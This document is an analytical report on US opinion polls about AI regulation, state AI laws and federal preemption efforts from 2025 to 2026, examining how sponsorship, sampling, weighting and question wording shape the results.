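# US polls on AI regulation, state AI laws and trust in tech companies, compared with federal policy

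## Background: the attempts to block state AI laws, and how to read a poll about them

In the United States, both Congress and the state legislatures can regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and the states have been more active. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a New York University count of 107 AI laws that forty-one states passed in 2024. Most were narrow. Twenty-two states, for instance, barred the use of AI to make sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. Since 2025, the White House and some members of Congress have tried to block or limit state regulation of AI. Over the same period, pollsters have asked Americans what rules they want, who should write them and whether they trust the companies that build AI. Several of the groups that paid for these polls have a stake in the results.

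### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

The federal power at issue is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Congress can write the override explicitly into a statute, or a court can infer it, for example where nobody could obey both the federal and the state rule. *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), sets out the usual arguments for and against broad preemption. Supporters want uniform rules for businesses that sell nationwide, and they trust federal agencies to have the expertise. Opponents want states to be free to experiment, and they think state and local rule-makers answer more directly to voters.

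How much power a preemptive law takes from the states depends on its form. A federal floor is a national minimum that leaves states free to be stricter. ChangeLab Solutions (2025), a public health law group, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, under which a state may set tougher pollution standards than the federal ones but not weaker ones. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants a "strong federal floor of protections" for AI. A federal ceiling is a national standard that states may not exceed. Congress's nutrition labeling rules come close to a ceiling because, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount, states could enforce them but not change them. Those rules were tough, so a ceiling can still set a high standard.

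A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, and it can come without a federal rule to replace those laws. A moratorium without such a rule would be unusual. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that when Congress has displaced state laws, it has typically replaced them with a federal rule. They add that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private parties in that field.

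A Utah law bars mental health chatbots from soliciting users with advertisements. Utah could keep this law under a federal floor, but under a ceiling that covered chatbots, it could do so only if the national standard went at least as far. The moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have stopped Utah from enforcing the law for ten years, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). Someone could consistently want one national rule on chatbots and still object to ten years without any rule, so a poll about only one of these doesn't measure opinion on the other.

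### The federal attempts of 2025

The moratorium began in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's large tax and spending bill, which the House passed on May 22, 2025 by 215 votes to 214. Section 43201(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing, though not from passing, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted laws whose main purpose was to remove obstacles to AI, so long as they placed no special burdens on it, and any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. Criminal bans on deepfake pornography would have survived, but laws that rely on civil fines or lawsuits would not.

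IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* describes a House hearing held the day before the vote. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce witness asked for a "time out" so that Congress could settle the matter nationally. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that the pause would help small companies more than large ones. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it "blanket immunity" for technology companies.

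In the Senate, the moratorium was part of a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority to pass. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are not mainly about the budget out of such bills, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the moratorium a condition of federal funding. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reports that the June 5 version added $500 million for AI infrastructure to a federal broadband program, the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD). A state that wanted a share of that money would have to pause its AI rules.

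Cruz said defiant states would risk losing only the new $500 million. Democrats replied, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), that the text put the condition on the program's full $42 billion. Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers who analyzed the wording, thought a court would most likely agree with the Democrats, whose reading left states little real choice.

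Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors opposed the proposal. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried about her state's protections for children and consumers, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws. The deal collapsed during the final session of amendments. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports. Trump signed the bill without it on July 4.

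The 99–1 vote marked the end of a failed negotiation and doesn't show that ninety-nine senators opposed preemption. All 100 senators voted and only Tillis voted against striking the provision, so Cruz must have voted to strike it. Not all opponents of the moratorium wanted to leave AI to the states, either. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat and a sponsor of the amendment, welcomed the result partly because it let senators work on "a new federal framework".

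In the autumn, House leaders planned to revive preemption by putting it into the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass, according to MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025). Trump wrote in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". LawAI, a legal research institute, thought the defense bill effort was unlikely to succeed. Federal law still had no national standard when Trump issued an executive order instead on December 11.

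An executive order instructs federal agencies. It cannot repeal a state law, and Executive Order 14365 does not purport to. Its stated aim, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is a "minimally burdensome national standard", and "until such a national standard exists" it sets agencies to work on the state laws that the administration finds most onerous:

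- The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying onerous state laws, and to make states with such laws ineligible for some of the remaining BEAD money, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies had to consider withholding discretionary grants from states that pass or enforce conflicting AI laws.
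- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs".

According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, only the Justice Department acted on time. The department set up the task force on January 9, 2026, but the other initiatives due by March 11 were late.

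Section 8 of the order directs two White House advisers to draft a legislative recommendation for a federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws (a ceiling, in the terms above). The draft may not propose to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (other than general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI, and the order allows for "other topics" to be exempted. These exemptions limit only the recommendation to Congress, so Section 8 doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from counting one against a state. A poll question that describes the president's policy as exempting such laws would be accurate about the legislation he asked for but doubtful about the rest of the order.

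The order singles out one state law, Colorado's, which Trump accused of pushing AI models toward false results to avoid unequal outcomes between groups. The 2024 act required developers of systems used for decisions on matters such as housing, jobs and health care to document them, assess them for bias and take reasonable care against discrimination. In May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a narrower law on transparency and consumer rights. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal, but Governor Jared Polis had called legislators back in August 2025, months before the order, to reconsider the act.

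### Who runs the polls and who pays

Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan research organization that is funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts and takes no positions on policy. Gallup is a commercial polling and consulting company that does much of its AI polling with partners. One partner is the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and other technologies. Another is Bentley University, a business-focused university in Massachusetts that studies how the public sees business. YouGov is a commercial firm based in London that publishes its own polls and sells its services to clients on any side of a question.

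Other sponsors want particular laws. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) aims to persuade the public and policymakers of an "urgent need for public oversight of AI" (*New Polling*, 2026), and a sister organization campaigns for AI legislation. Scholars at the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, were criticizing the moratorium when the institute hired YouGov to ask about it. Common Sense Media reviews films, games and apps for parents and lobbies for laws, including state laws, to protect children online. TechNet is a trade association of technology companies, which would have to comply with the state laws, and it favors a single national standard instead.

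A sponsored poll's numbers can still be accurate, but the sponsor chooses which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline. The exact question wording therefore deserves more attention than the press release.

### Samples and margins of error

Pew and Gallup use probability panels for their main surveys on AI. They choose households at random from lists that cover nearly the whole country and invite people to join, so nobody can volunteer. YouGov and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) use opt-in panels, whose members signed up themselves. The pollster then weights the answers, so if the sample has too few young men, each young man in it counts for more than one person. In its polls of early 2026, AIPI weighted by gender, race, education, age and the 2024 presidential result, and also by whether respondents passed attention checks, meant to catch people who click through without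 reading.

Weighting corrects imbalances only in the traits the pollster chooses to weight by. People who answer online surveys for small rewards may well be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, which could affect poll results about AI. Probability panels have a milder version of this problem because many of the people they invite decline.

Polls also differ in whom they aim to represent. Pew and Gallup usually report on all adults. Other pollsters report on registered voters or on likely voters, whom each pollster identifies in its own way from past voting or stated intentions. Likely voters are older on average than adults in general, and in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 73% of voters 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Polls of voters are useful to a senator thinking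 about reelection, but a claim about what "Americans" want should also take into account adults who don't vote.

The margin of error measures how much a poll's result could vary by chance, depending on who is sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result of *p*, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when *p* is one half, which gives 0.98/√*n*. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) poll of June 2026 had 1,007 respondents, so this formula gives 0.98/31.7, or about ±3.1 points, while AIPI reports ±4.2.

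Weighting probably explains the larger margin. When some answers count for much more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people, so chance affects it more. Suppose half of a sample of 1,007 people counts for 0.5 each and the other half for 1.5. The standard approximation, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares, makes that sample equivalent to about 806 people chosen at random. A margin of ±4.2 points corresponds to a random sample of (0.98/0.042)², or about 545 people. If weighting explains the whole gap, AIPI's 1,007 likely voters provide only as much information as that smaller sample. The institute's two battleground polls from early 2026 show a similar reduction in effective sample size.

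| AIPI poll | Respondents | Margin if simple random | Reported margin | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely voters, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | about 545 |
| Toss-up House districts, January 2026 | 2,830 | ±1.8 | ±2.4 | about 1,670 |
| Competitive Senate states, February 2026 | 3,969 | ±1.6 | ±2.1 | about 2,180 |

The wider margin better reflects the poll's error, but for an opt-in panel it still assumes that weighting has removed any bias in who signed up. Subgroups also have much larger margins. For a hundred young voters within a larger poll, the margin is nearly ten points even before accounting for weighting. The margin on the gap between two answers can be almost twice the margin on either one, so a five-point lead in a poll with a four-point margin may be due to chance.

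A poll's margin of error does not account for the effect of question wording. The Institute for Family Studies asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 about "legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". The poll did not mention federal rules that would replace the state ones. This was fair because the House text included no such rules, but we cannot infer from the answers what the same people would think of a bill that did.

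Answers to a forced-choice question, which makes respondents pick between stated options, depend on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between banning a local data center and allowing one with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was a center with mandatory safeguards, 38% chose the identically worded ban. The 19-point difference is more than four times the poll's margin of error, and it doesn't imply that respondents were confused. Anyone who prefers safeguards to a ban, and a ban to no rules, would choose the ban in the first question but not in the second. Both figures are sound, but neither measures support for a ban in general.

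## What Pew and Gallup find on regulation and on trust in AI companies

In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults about AI. Between August and October, it asked many of the same questions of 1,013 experts who work on or study AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Similarly, 47% of the experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life. But the two groups gave similar answers about regulation.

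### Who the experts were

No list of American AI experts exists, so Pew Research Center built one from authors and presenters at 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. Some were research meetings, such as NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and others dealt with business, ethics or government. Pew identified 8,377 people who might qualify and invited the 7,933 whose email addresses it found. The first invitations produced very few completed surveys, so Pew rewrote them and eventually offered a $25 gift card. About 13% of the people on the list took part.

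Pew left the AI experts' answers unweighted because it had no benchmark for the makeup of this group, as it has for US adults. Brian Kennedy, one of the researchers, said in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that the results do not represent all AI experts.

The makeup of the sample can change the headline figure substantially. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that roughly three quarters of the expert respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%. The gap is therefore real, but its exact size means little because it depends on the sample's gender balance.

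### Regulation and confidence in 2024

Pew asked whether people worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or that it would not go far enough. About six in ten adults and 56% of the experts worried more that it would not go far enough. So did 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans, counting independents who lean toward each party (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*). Another 16% of the public and 21% of the experts were unsure.

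The experts and the public agreed on this question, but they may have wanted different rules. A researcher worried about biased hiring software and a parent worried about chatbots could both have said that regulation would not go far enough. The question also did not mention the states, so someone who expected too little regulation from Washington might have wanted either a strong national law or action by state legislatures.

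Most of the public (62%) and most of the experts (53%) had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Most also had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly (59% of the public and 55% of the experts).

The experts' view of companies depended heavily on where they worked. Among those at colleges and universities, 60% lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private businesses. The two groups held similar views of the government, so the industry experts were not just more trusting overall. They may know more about how companies behave, or they may be inclined to think well of their employers, but the survey doesn't show which. A sample with more industry experts would have put the overall expert figure below 55%, so its closeness to the public's 59% is partly due to whom Pew reached.

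### After the change of president

Joe Biden was president when Pew asked these questions in 2024. In February 2026, with Donald Trump in office, Pew asked 5,119 adults the two confidence questions again. The results in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) show little change in the totals and large changes within the parties:

| Little or no confidence in | August 2024 | February 2026 |
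|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively: all adults | 62% | 67% |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly: all adults | 59% | 59% |
| Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats | 59% | 65% |

The changes within the parties are too large to be due to chance. In 2026 the margin of error was a little over two points for each party, so the margin on a change between two such surveys is about three points. The five-point rise among all adults is also too large to be due to chance. It came from the share with no confidence at all in the government, which went from 21% to 26%, while the share answering "not too much" stayed at 41%.

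One explanation is that people judge "the U.S. government" by the party that runs it. That would fit the rise in Republicans' confidence and the fall in Democrats' after January 2025. An earlier survey suggests that the shift happened quickly. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The House did not pass the moratorium until May, so the vote cannot explain why Republicans already trusted the country to regulate AI more than Democrats did.

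Policy may still have played a part. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI risks in January 2025, which gave Democrats who valued the order a reason beyond party loyalty to lose confidence. The president and the policy changed together, so these surveys cannot separate the two effects.

Party loyalty also doesn't explain why confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively is so low. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 54% of Democrats lacked that confidence, and in 2026, under a Republican president, 61% of Republicans lacked it.

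The answers about companies are harder to interpret, because elections do not change who runs them. Democrats and Republicans agreed about companies in 2024 but were twelve points apart by 2026. Perhaps Democrats came to see the technology industry as allied with Trump, whose inauguration several of its best-known executives attended, but Pew did not ask about this.

The March 2025 survey also shows the effect of question wording. Overall, 44% of adults trusted the United States "a lot" or "some" to regulate AI, while 47% had little or no trust. On the confidence question, by contrast, only 29% chose "some" or a more positive answer in 2024, and only 25% did in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026). The March question asked about "the U.S." rather than its government. The survey also covered the European Union and China, and comparison with China may have made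 the United States look better. Only the two confidence surveys used the same wording, so they are the better guide to change over time.

### Gallup on safety rules and speed

Pew's questions did not mention any drawback of regulation, but in 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked about one, slower development. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted capabilities developed as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

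In the same survey, 79% of respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Polls that name China have also found that voters prefer caution to speed. In a Fox News survey of registered voters that Balara (2025) describes, eight in ten favored careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, which draws on a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, found that voters preferred rules even at the risk of losing the American lead.

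The 80% figure is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one question, but Gallup did not ask about any specific rule. It also asked about "maintaining" rules when the country had no general federal law on AI safety, so respondents could have been thinking of privacy laws, state laws or rules they assumed must exist. Someone who liked the existing rules and opposed any new ones would have sided with the 80%. The result is good evidence that few people want to trade away protections for speed, but much weaker evidence of support for any new law.

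Gallup also combined AI safety with data security. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, so some of Gallup's 80% may care mainly about data security and have little interest in measures such as safety tests for advanced models.

Gallup found that 54% of respondents said the US government should make AI rules for private companies, 53% said companies should work together on a shared set, and only 16% wanted each company to write its own. These shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could apparently choose more than one answer, and the near tie between government and industry doesn't mean the country is split. A respondent might want both federal requirements and technical standards that companies develop together. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) made voters choose, and they preferred government-led standards to company-led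 ones by 62% to 24%.

When asked who should test AI systems for safety before release, 72% of respondents chose independent experts, 48% chose the government and 37% chose each company.

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026. The summary in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) covers AI use, trust in the technology, training and the economy, but gives no new figure for how many people prefer AI rules to faster development. The earlier 80% figure is best treated as a measure of opinion in 2025, and it can't show whether the later fight over state laws changed anyone's mind.

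### Trust in businesses that use AI

Gallup and Bentley University ask adults how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share answering "a lot" or "some" rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026.

Young adults account for much of the recent fall in trust. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), trust among people aged 18 to 29 dropped from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. A single age group is a small sample, but its other answers also became more negative. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%.

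In Pew's February 2026 survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, compared with 35% of those 65 and over. Unfamiliarity can't explain the younger group's pessimism, because young adults use AI the most; 66% of those under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. Pew's result seems to conflict with AIPI's finding that older voters are more concerned, but the questions differ. AIPI asked voters to weigh concern against excitement, while Pew asked for a forecast, and 21% of the older group were unsure. AIPI's use of an opt-in panel may also contribute to the difference.

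In this series, Republicans remained the most trusting party group in 2026, but their trust fell from 41% to 35%, the largest drop of any group. Trump was president during both surveys, so a change in the White House cannot explain the drop.

"Businesses" and Pew's "U.S. companies" are both broad terms. A respondent might have been thinking of an insurer that uses AI to process claims or an employer that uses it to screen applicants. Neither series measures trust in OpenAI, Anthropic or other companies that build the most advanced models, so neither shows whether people trust those companies more or less than business in general.

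### Wanting rules from a government one does not trust

Many Americans want more AI regulation but don't trust the government to provide it. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports on a University of Southern California (USC) survey of 2,980 adults in October 2026. In the survey, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 59% did not trust the national government at all to act in society's best interest on data centers. The two shares add up to 135%, so at least 35% of respondents gave both answers.

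The two views are fairly easy to reconcile, because someone who expects the government to do too little about AI will for that reason have little confidence that it will regulate effectively. Pew's two questions may partly reflect the same complaint. One expert Pew interviewed thought regulation was very important, but said that members of Congress didn't seem to understand AI at all in their hearings, and doubted that they could bring in enough people who did.

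Many Democrats' distrust also seems to be aimed at the Trump administration in particular. In Pew's March 2025 survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while only 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, a third trusted the European Union, and a larger share trusted the United States. A Democrat could support strict regulation and still not want this administration to write it.

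People may also distrust the companies more than they distrust the government. In the USC survey, which applied one standard to both, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's best interest on data centers, 12 points more than for the national government. In Pew's 2026 figures, more adults lacked confidence in the government (67%) than in companies (59%), but Pew asked whether the government would be *effective* and whether companies would be *responsible*. Someone might doubt the government's competence and the companies' motives, and the two percentages would not show which doubt mattered more.

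Consistent with these findings, Gallup's respondents preferred that independent experts do the testing, rather than the government or the companies. That preference does not make government unnecessary, because a company can decline tests unless a law requires them. Gallup also did not ask who should choose the experts or act on their results.

It is less clear whether distrust of companies makes people want regulation. The USC paper calls distrust of big technology companies a "key predictor" of wanting it, but the figures it gives show only how common each view is, not how much more likely distrustful people are to want regulation. Republicans were slightly less distrustful of the companies than other Americans and also less likely to want more regulation, which is consistent with this claim. But Republicans and Democrats differ in many other ways that could explain both differences.

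Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no statistically significant association between support for AI regulation and trust in either technology firms or government. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States, and asked how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Their analysis accounted for age, education, other traits and differences between countries. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, as were those who knew more about AI.

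If perceived risk drives the demand for rules, that would largely explain how someone can want AI regulated while having a low opinion of every institution that might do the job. Gallup's 2025 survey offers some support, because people's trust in AI itself was related to their views on rules. Of those who wanted to maintain the rules, 30% trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who put speed first.

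The seven-country result does not rule out a link in the United States, because it pools all seven countries, including China and India, where trust in firms and in government may mean something different. It also concerns support for regulation in general, which was high almost everywhere, leaving less variation to explain.

The same study included an experiment closer to the choice lawmakers face. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. The researchers randomly varied three features to estimate how much each affected the choice: whether the proposal put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Across the seven countries, putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either other feature. American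 respondents also preferred government authority to control by the firms, but the experiment did not compare federal with state authority.

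## Whether voters want state AI laws blocked

American pollsters have often asked whether the federal government or the states should have authority over AI, a choice the seven-country experiment left out. Opponents of preemption cite polls in which voters reject it by about three to one, while supporters cite polls in which voters prefer a single national policy by about the same margin. Both results can be right because the pollsters asked different questions.

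### Polls about blocking the states

The polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters for Common Sense Media around the time the House passed the moratorium. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed a budget bill provision that would block states from regulating AI for ten years. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%, although their party's leaders were promoting it.

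Other questions in the same poll were more slanted. For example, 81% agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The loaded wording makes agreement more likely, so the 59% is better evidence than the 81%.

In June 2025, YouGov asked a more plainly worded question for the Institute for Family Studies, about legislation to block state regulation of AI for ten years. Among people who had voted in 2024, 55% opposed the legislation, including 36% who opposed it strongly, while 18% supported it and 27% were unsure.

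In November 2025, when House leaders hoped to attach preemption to the defense bill, the Institute for Family Studies asked about adding a provision to a military spending bill "that would block states from regulating ...". The institute's *Poll* found 57% opposed and 19% in favor. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%, with 32% unsure, and Harris voters opposed it by 70% to 14%. The choice of bill probably mattered little, since the totals barely differ from June's, though some respondents may have objected to using a military bill.

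The poll with the largest sample suggests a less lopsided split. YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025) asked 14,928 adults a single question on November 26, about blocking states from "passing their own laws regulating AI". The five answers drew 30%, 20%, 19%, 17% and 14%, but which share belongs to which answer is unconfirmed. If the question used the usual scale, with two degrees of support, two of opposition and "not sure", neither side can have had more than about half. Opposition would then be below the 57% that the institute found among voters in the same month, perhaps because adults who don't vote are less likely to have a view.

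### Polls about a single national policy

Supporters of preemption rely mainly on two surveys that Morning Consult ran for TechNet. In TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), conducted in June, 76% of 2,065 registered voters preferred "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence", while 24% chose the alternative, "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) found almost the same split in November, 75% to 25% among 1,978 voters.

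Linda Moore, TechNet's chief executive, wrote in TechNet (2025) that state legislators had introduced over 1,000 AI bills that year, many with incompatible requirements. On this view, conflicting state laws slow American companies in their race with China and hurt startups more than large companies, which can better afford lawyers in every state.

In TechNet's June poll, 67% of respondents were concerned that fragmented state laws would make it harder to beat adversaries like China, and 69% agreed that keeping up with fifty changing sets of laws would make it harder for smaller companies to develop AI.

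TechNet's claim about expertise has weaker support. In its summary, TechNet says 69% think state and local governments lack the knowledge to identify security vulnerabilities. But respondents saw a statement that those governments only "may not" have this knowledge and that they "should not set national security standards". Someone who considers national security a federal job could agree with both parts without doubting that a state can write rules for chatbots.

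TechNet asked its main question twice in each survey, the second time near the end, after a series of questions that mostly presented the case against state laws. In both surveys 71% chose the national policy the first time, and the arguments added only about four points, so they explain little of the 76%.

When pollsters first asked the question, in June, the context wasn't entirely neutral either. The question came just after one about China winning the AI race and a statement that a national standard would let America set standards for the world.

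Independent polls also find a preference for federal leadership. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a survey of 1,330 adults from a probability panel in February and March 2026. In that survey, 52% said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% said state governments should, and 33% were unsure. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that Trump voters preferred federal to state regulation by 59% to 24% and Harris voters by 51% to 27%.

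Few voters want the president to decide how AI is regulated. When TechNet asked in November who should decide on AI laws, 49% chose Congress and 17% the president. Fox News gave registered voters more options in December, days after Trump's executive order. In that poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Congress and the president together led the states by only nine points.

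### How both majorities can exist

The table compares the Institute for Family Studies' questions with TechNet's.

| Poll | Proposal | Information in or before the question | "Not sure" offered | Federal rules instead of state ones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Block state regulation for ten years | No arguments in the question | Yes | Not mentioned | 55% oppose, 18% support |
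| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Block state regulation through a military spending bill | No arguments in the question | Yes | Not mentioned | 57% oppose, 19% support |
| TechNet, June 2025, first asking | One national policy or fifty state policies | Questions on China and national standards | No | Yes | 71% national, 29% states |
| TechNet, June 2025, second asking | The same | Nine more questions, mostly on problems with state laws | No | Yes | 76% national, 24% states |

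The most important difference between the polls is that TechNet offered respondents one national policy in exchange for fifty state policies, while the institute's questions mentioned nothing in return. If both June samples represent roughly the same voters, at least a quarter of them must both oppose the moratorium and prefer a national policy, because the shares holding each view, 55% and 71%, add up to 126%.

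TechNet's poll had no "not sure" option, which makes its majority look firmer than it is. On other questions in the June survey, where respondents could say they didn't know, around a fifth often did. But the missing option doesn't explain the preference for national policy, because 78% of Annenberg's respondents who gave an opinion also chose the federal government, close to TechNet's figure. In the institute's June poll, 75% of those with an opinion opposed the moratorium.

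TechNet's poll also didn't let respondents choose both levels of government. The Echelon poll did, and 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Annenberg asked who should "take the lead", which also allows for the other level to act.

TechNet's own survey suggests that many who chose a national policy expected states to keep a role. In June, 70% agreed that national standards would be crucial and "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". TechNet presented this statement before repeating its main question, so some of the 76% may have had in mind federal minimum standards that states could add to. The surveys therefore don't show majority support for federal rules that states can't exceed, and the institute's polls don't show majority opposition to national rules.

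How a poll describes the two levels of government can also affect the answers. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, 53% of respondents in the Echelon poll trusted "state and local leaders" more than "politicians in Congress" to regulate AI appropriately. Annenberg, by contrast, found a 52% to 15% preference for federal leadership. The wording may explain some of the difference, because "politicians" is a less flattering word than "leaders". People can also think regulation is a national job and still have a low opinion of Congress.

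### States as a stopgap

In *AI Toplines* (2026), a June 2026 survey of likely voters by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), 50% said they would let states regulate AI "until Congress passes federal legislation", 20% would let states set their own rules with no such limit, 16% would not let states regulate AI at all, and 14% were unsure. The temporary option was the most popular among both Democrats (54%) and Republicans (47%).

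The AI Policy Institute adds the first two groups together and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could add the first and third groups and conclude that 66% accept an end to state regulation once Congress acts. Both totals include the first group, the half of respondents in the middle. They reject a moratorium without federal rules in place, but they may accept preemption later, and the question's wording left open whether states could add stricter rules to the federal ones.

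AIPI also calls preemption the "weakest-performing proposal" in the survey. This comparison is unfair because respondents chose between preemption and two other policies, while most proposals had only one alternative or were put to a yes-or-no question. Moreover, only 8% chose "no regulation" over mandatory safety standards.

AIPI's other forced choices are more informative about what voters want from regulation than about who should write it:

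- Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- Mandatory standards beat a ban on building more powerful AI by 66% to 21%.
- The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

The order of preference is consistent, with standards first, a ban second and no rules last. But support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was standards. That drop is more than twice the one between AIPI's two data center questions, which was similar among Republicans (49% to 29%) and Democrats (63% to 44%).

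Support for a moratorium could shift just as much depending on whether a poll presented the only alternative as strict state laws or as chaos among fifty states.

AIPI campaigns for regulation, so its choice of questions deserves suspicion. But it asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found majority support each time, from 59% to 78%, so a single loaded phrase cannot explain the results. It asked three of these as simple support-or-oppose questions and included critics' arguments, such as slower innovation and too much government control. Support was lowest for government tests of national security risks, which 59% supported and 23% opposed.

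But the eight questions aren't independent tests. AIPI wrote them all, and several mention bioweapons or cyberattacks, which would make almost any safeguard attractive. Its report describes some of the variations as split-sample experiments, in which different people see different versions, but the published results show no separate samples for these questions. Apparently the same people answered all eight, and anyone who had just supported one kind of review might want to be consistent on the next.

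AIPI seems to be right that most voters want more oversight, even if its exact percentages depend on its wording. Other polls support this better than the number of wordings does. Gallup found that 80% favored keeping safety rules, and Annenberg found in June and July 2026 that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Both used probability panels. But none of the eight questions mentions state laws, so they don't show whether this majority supports or opposes preemption.

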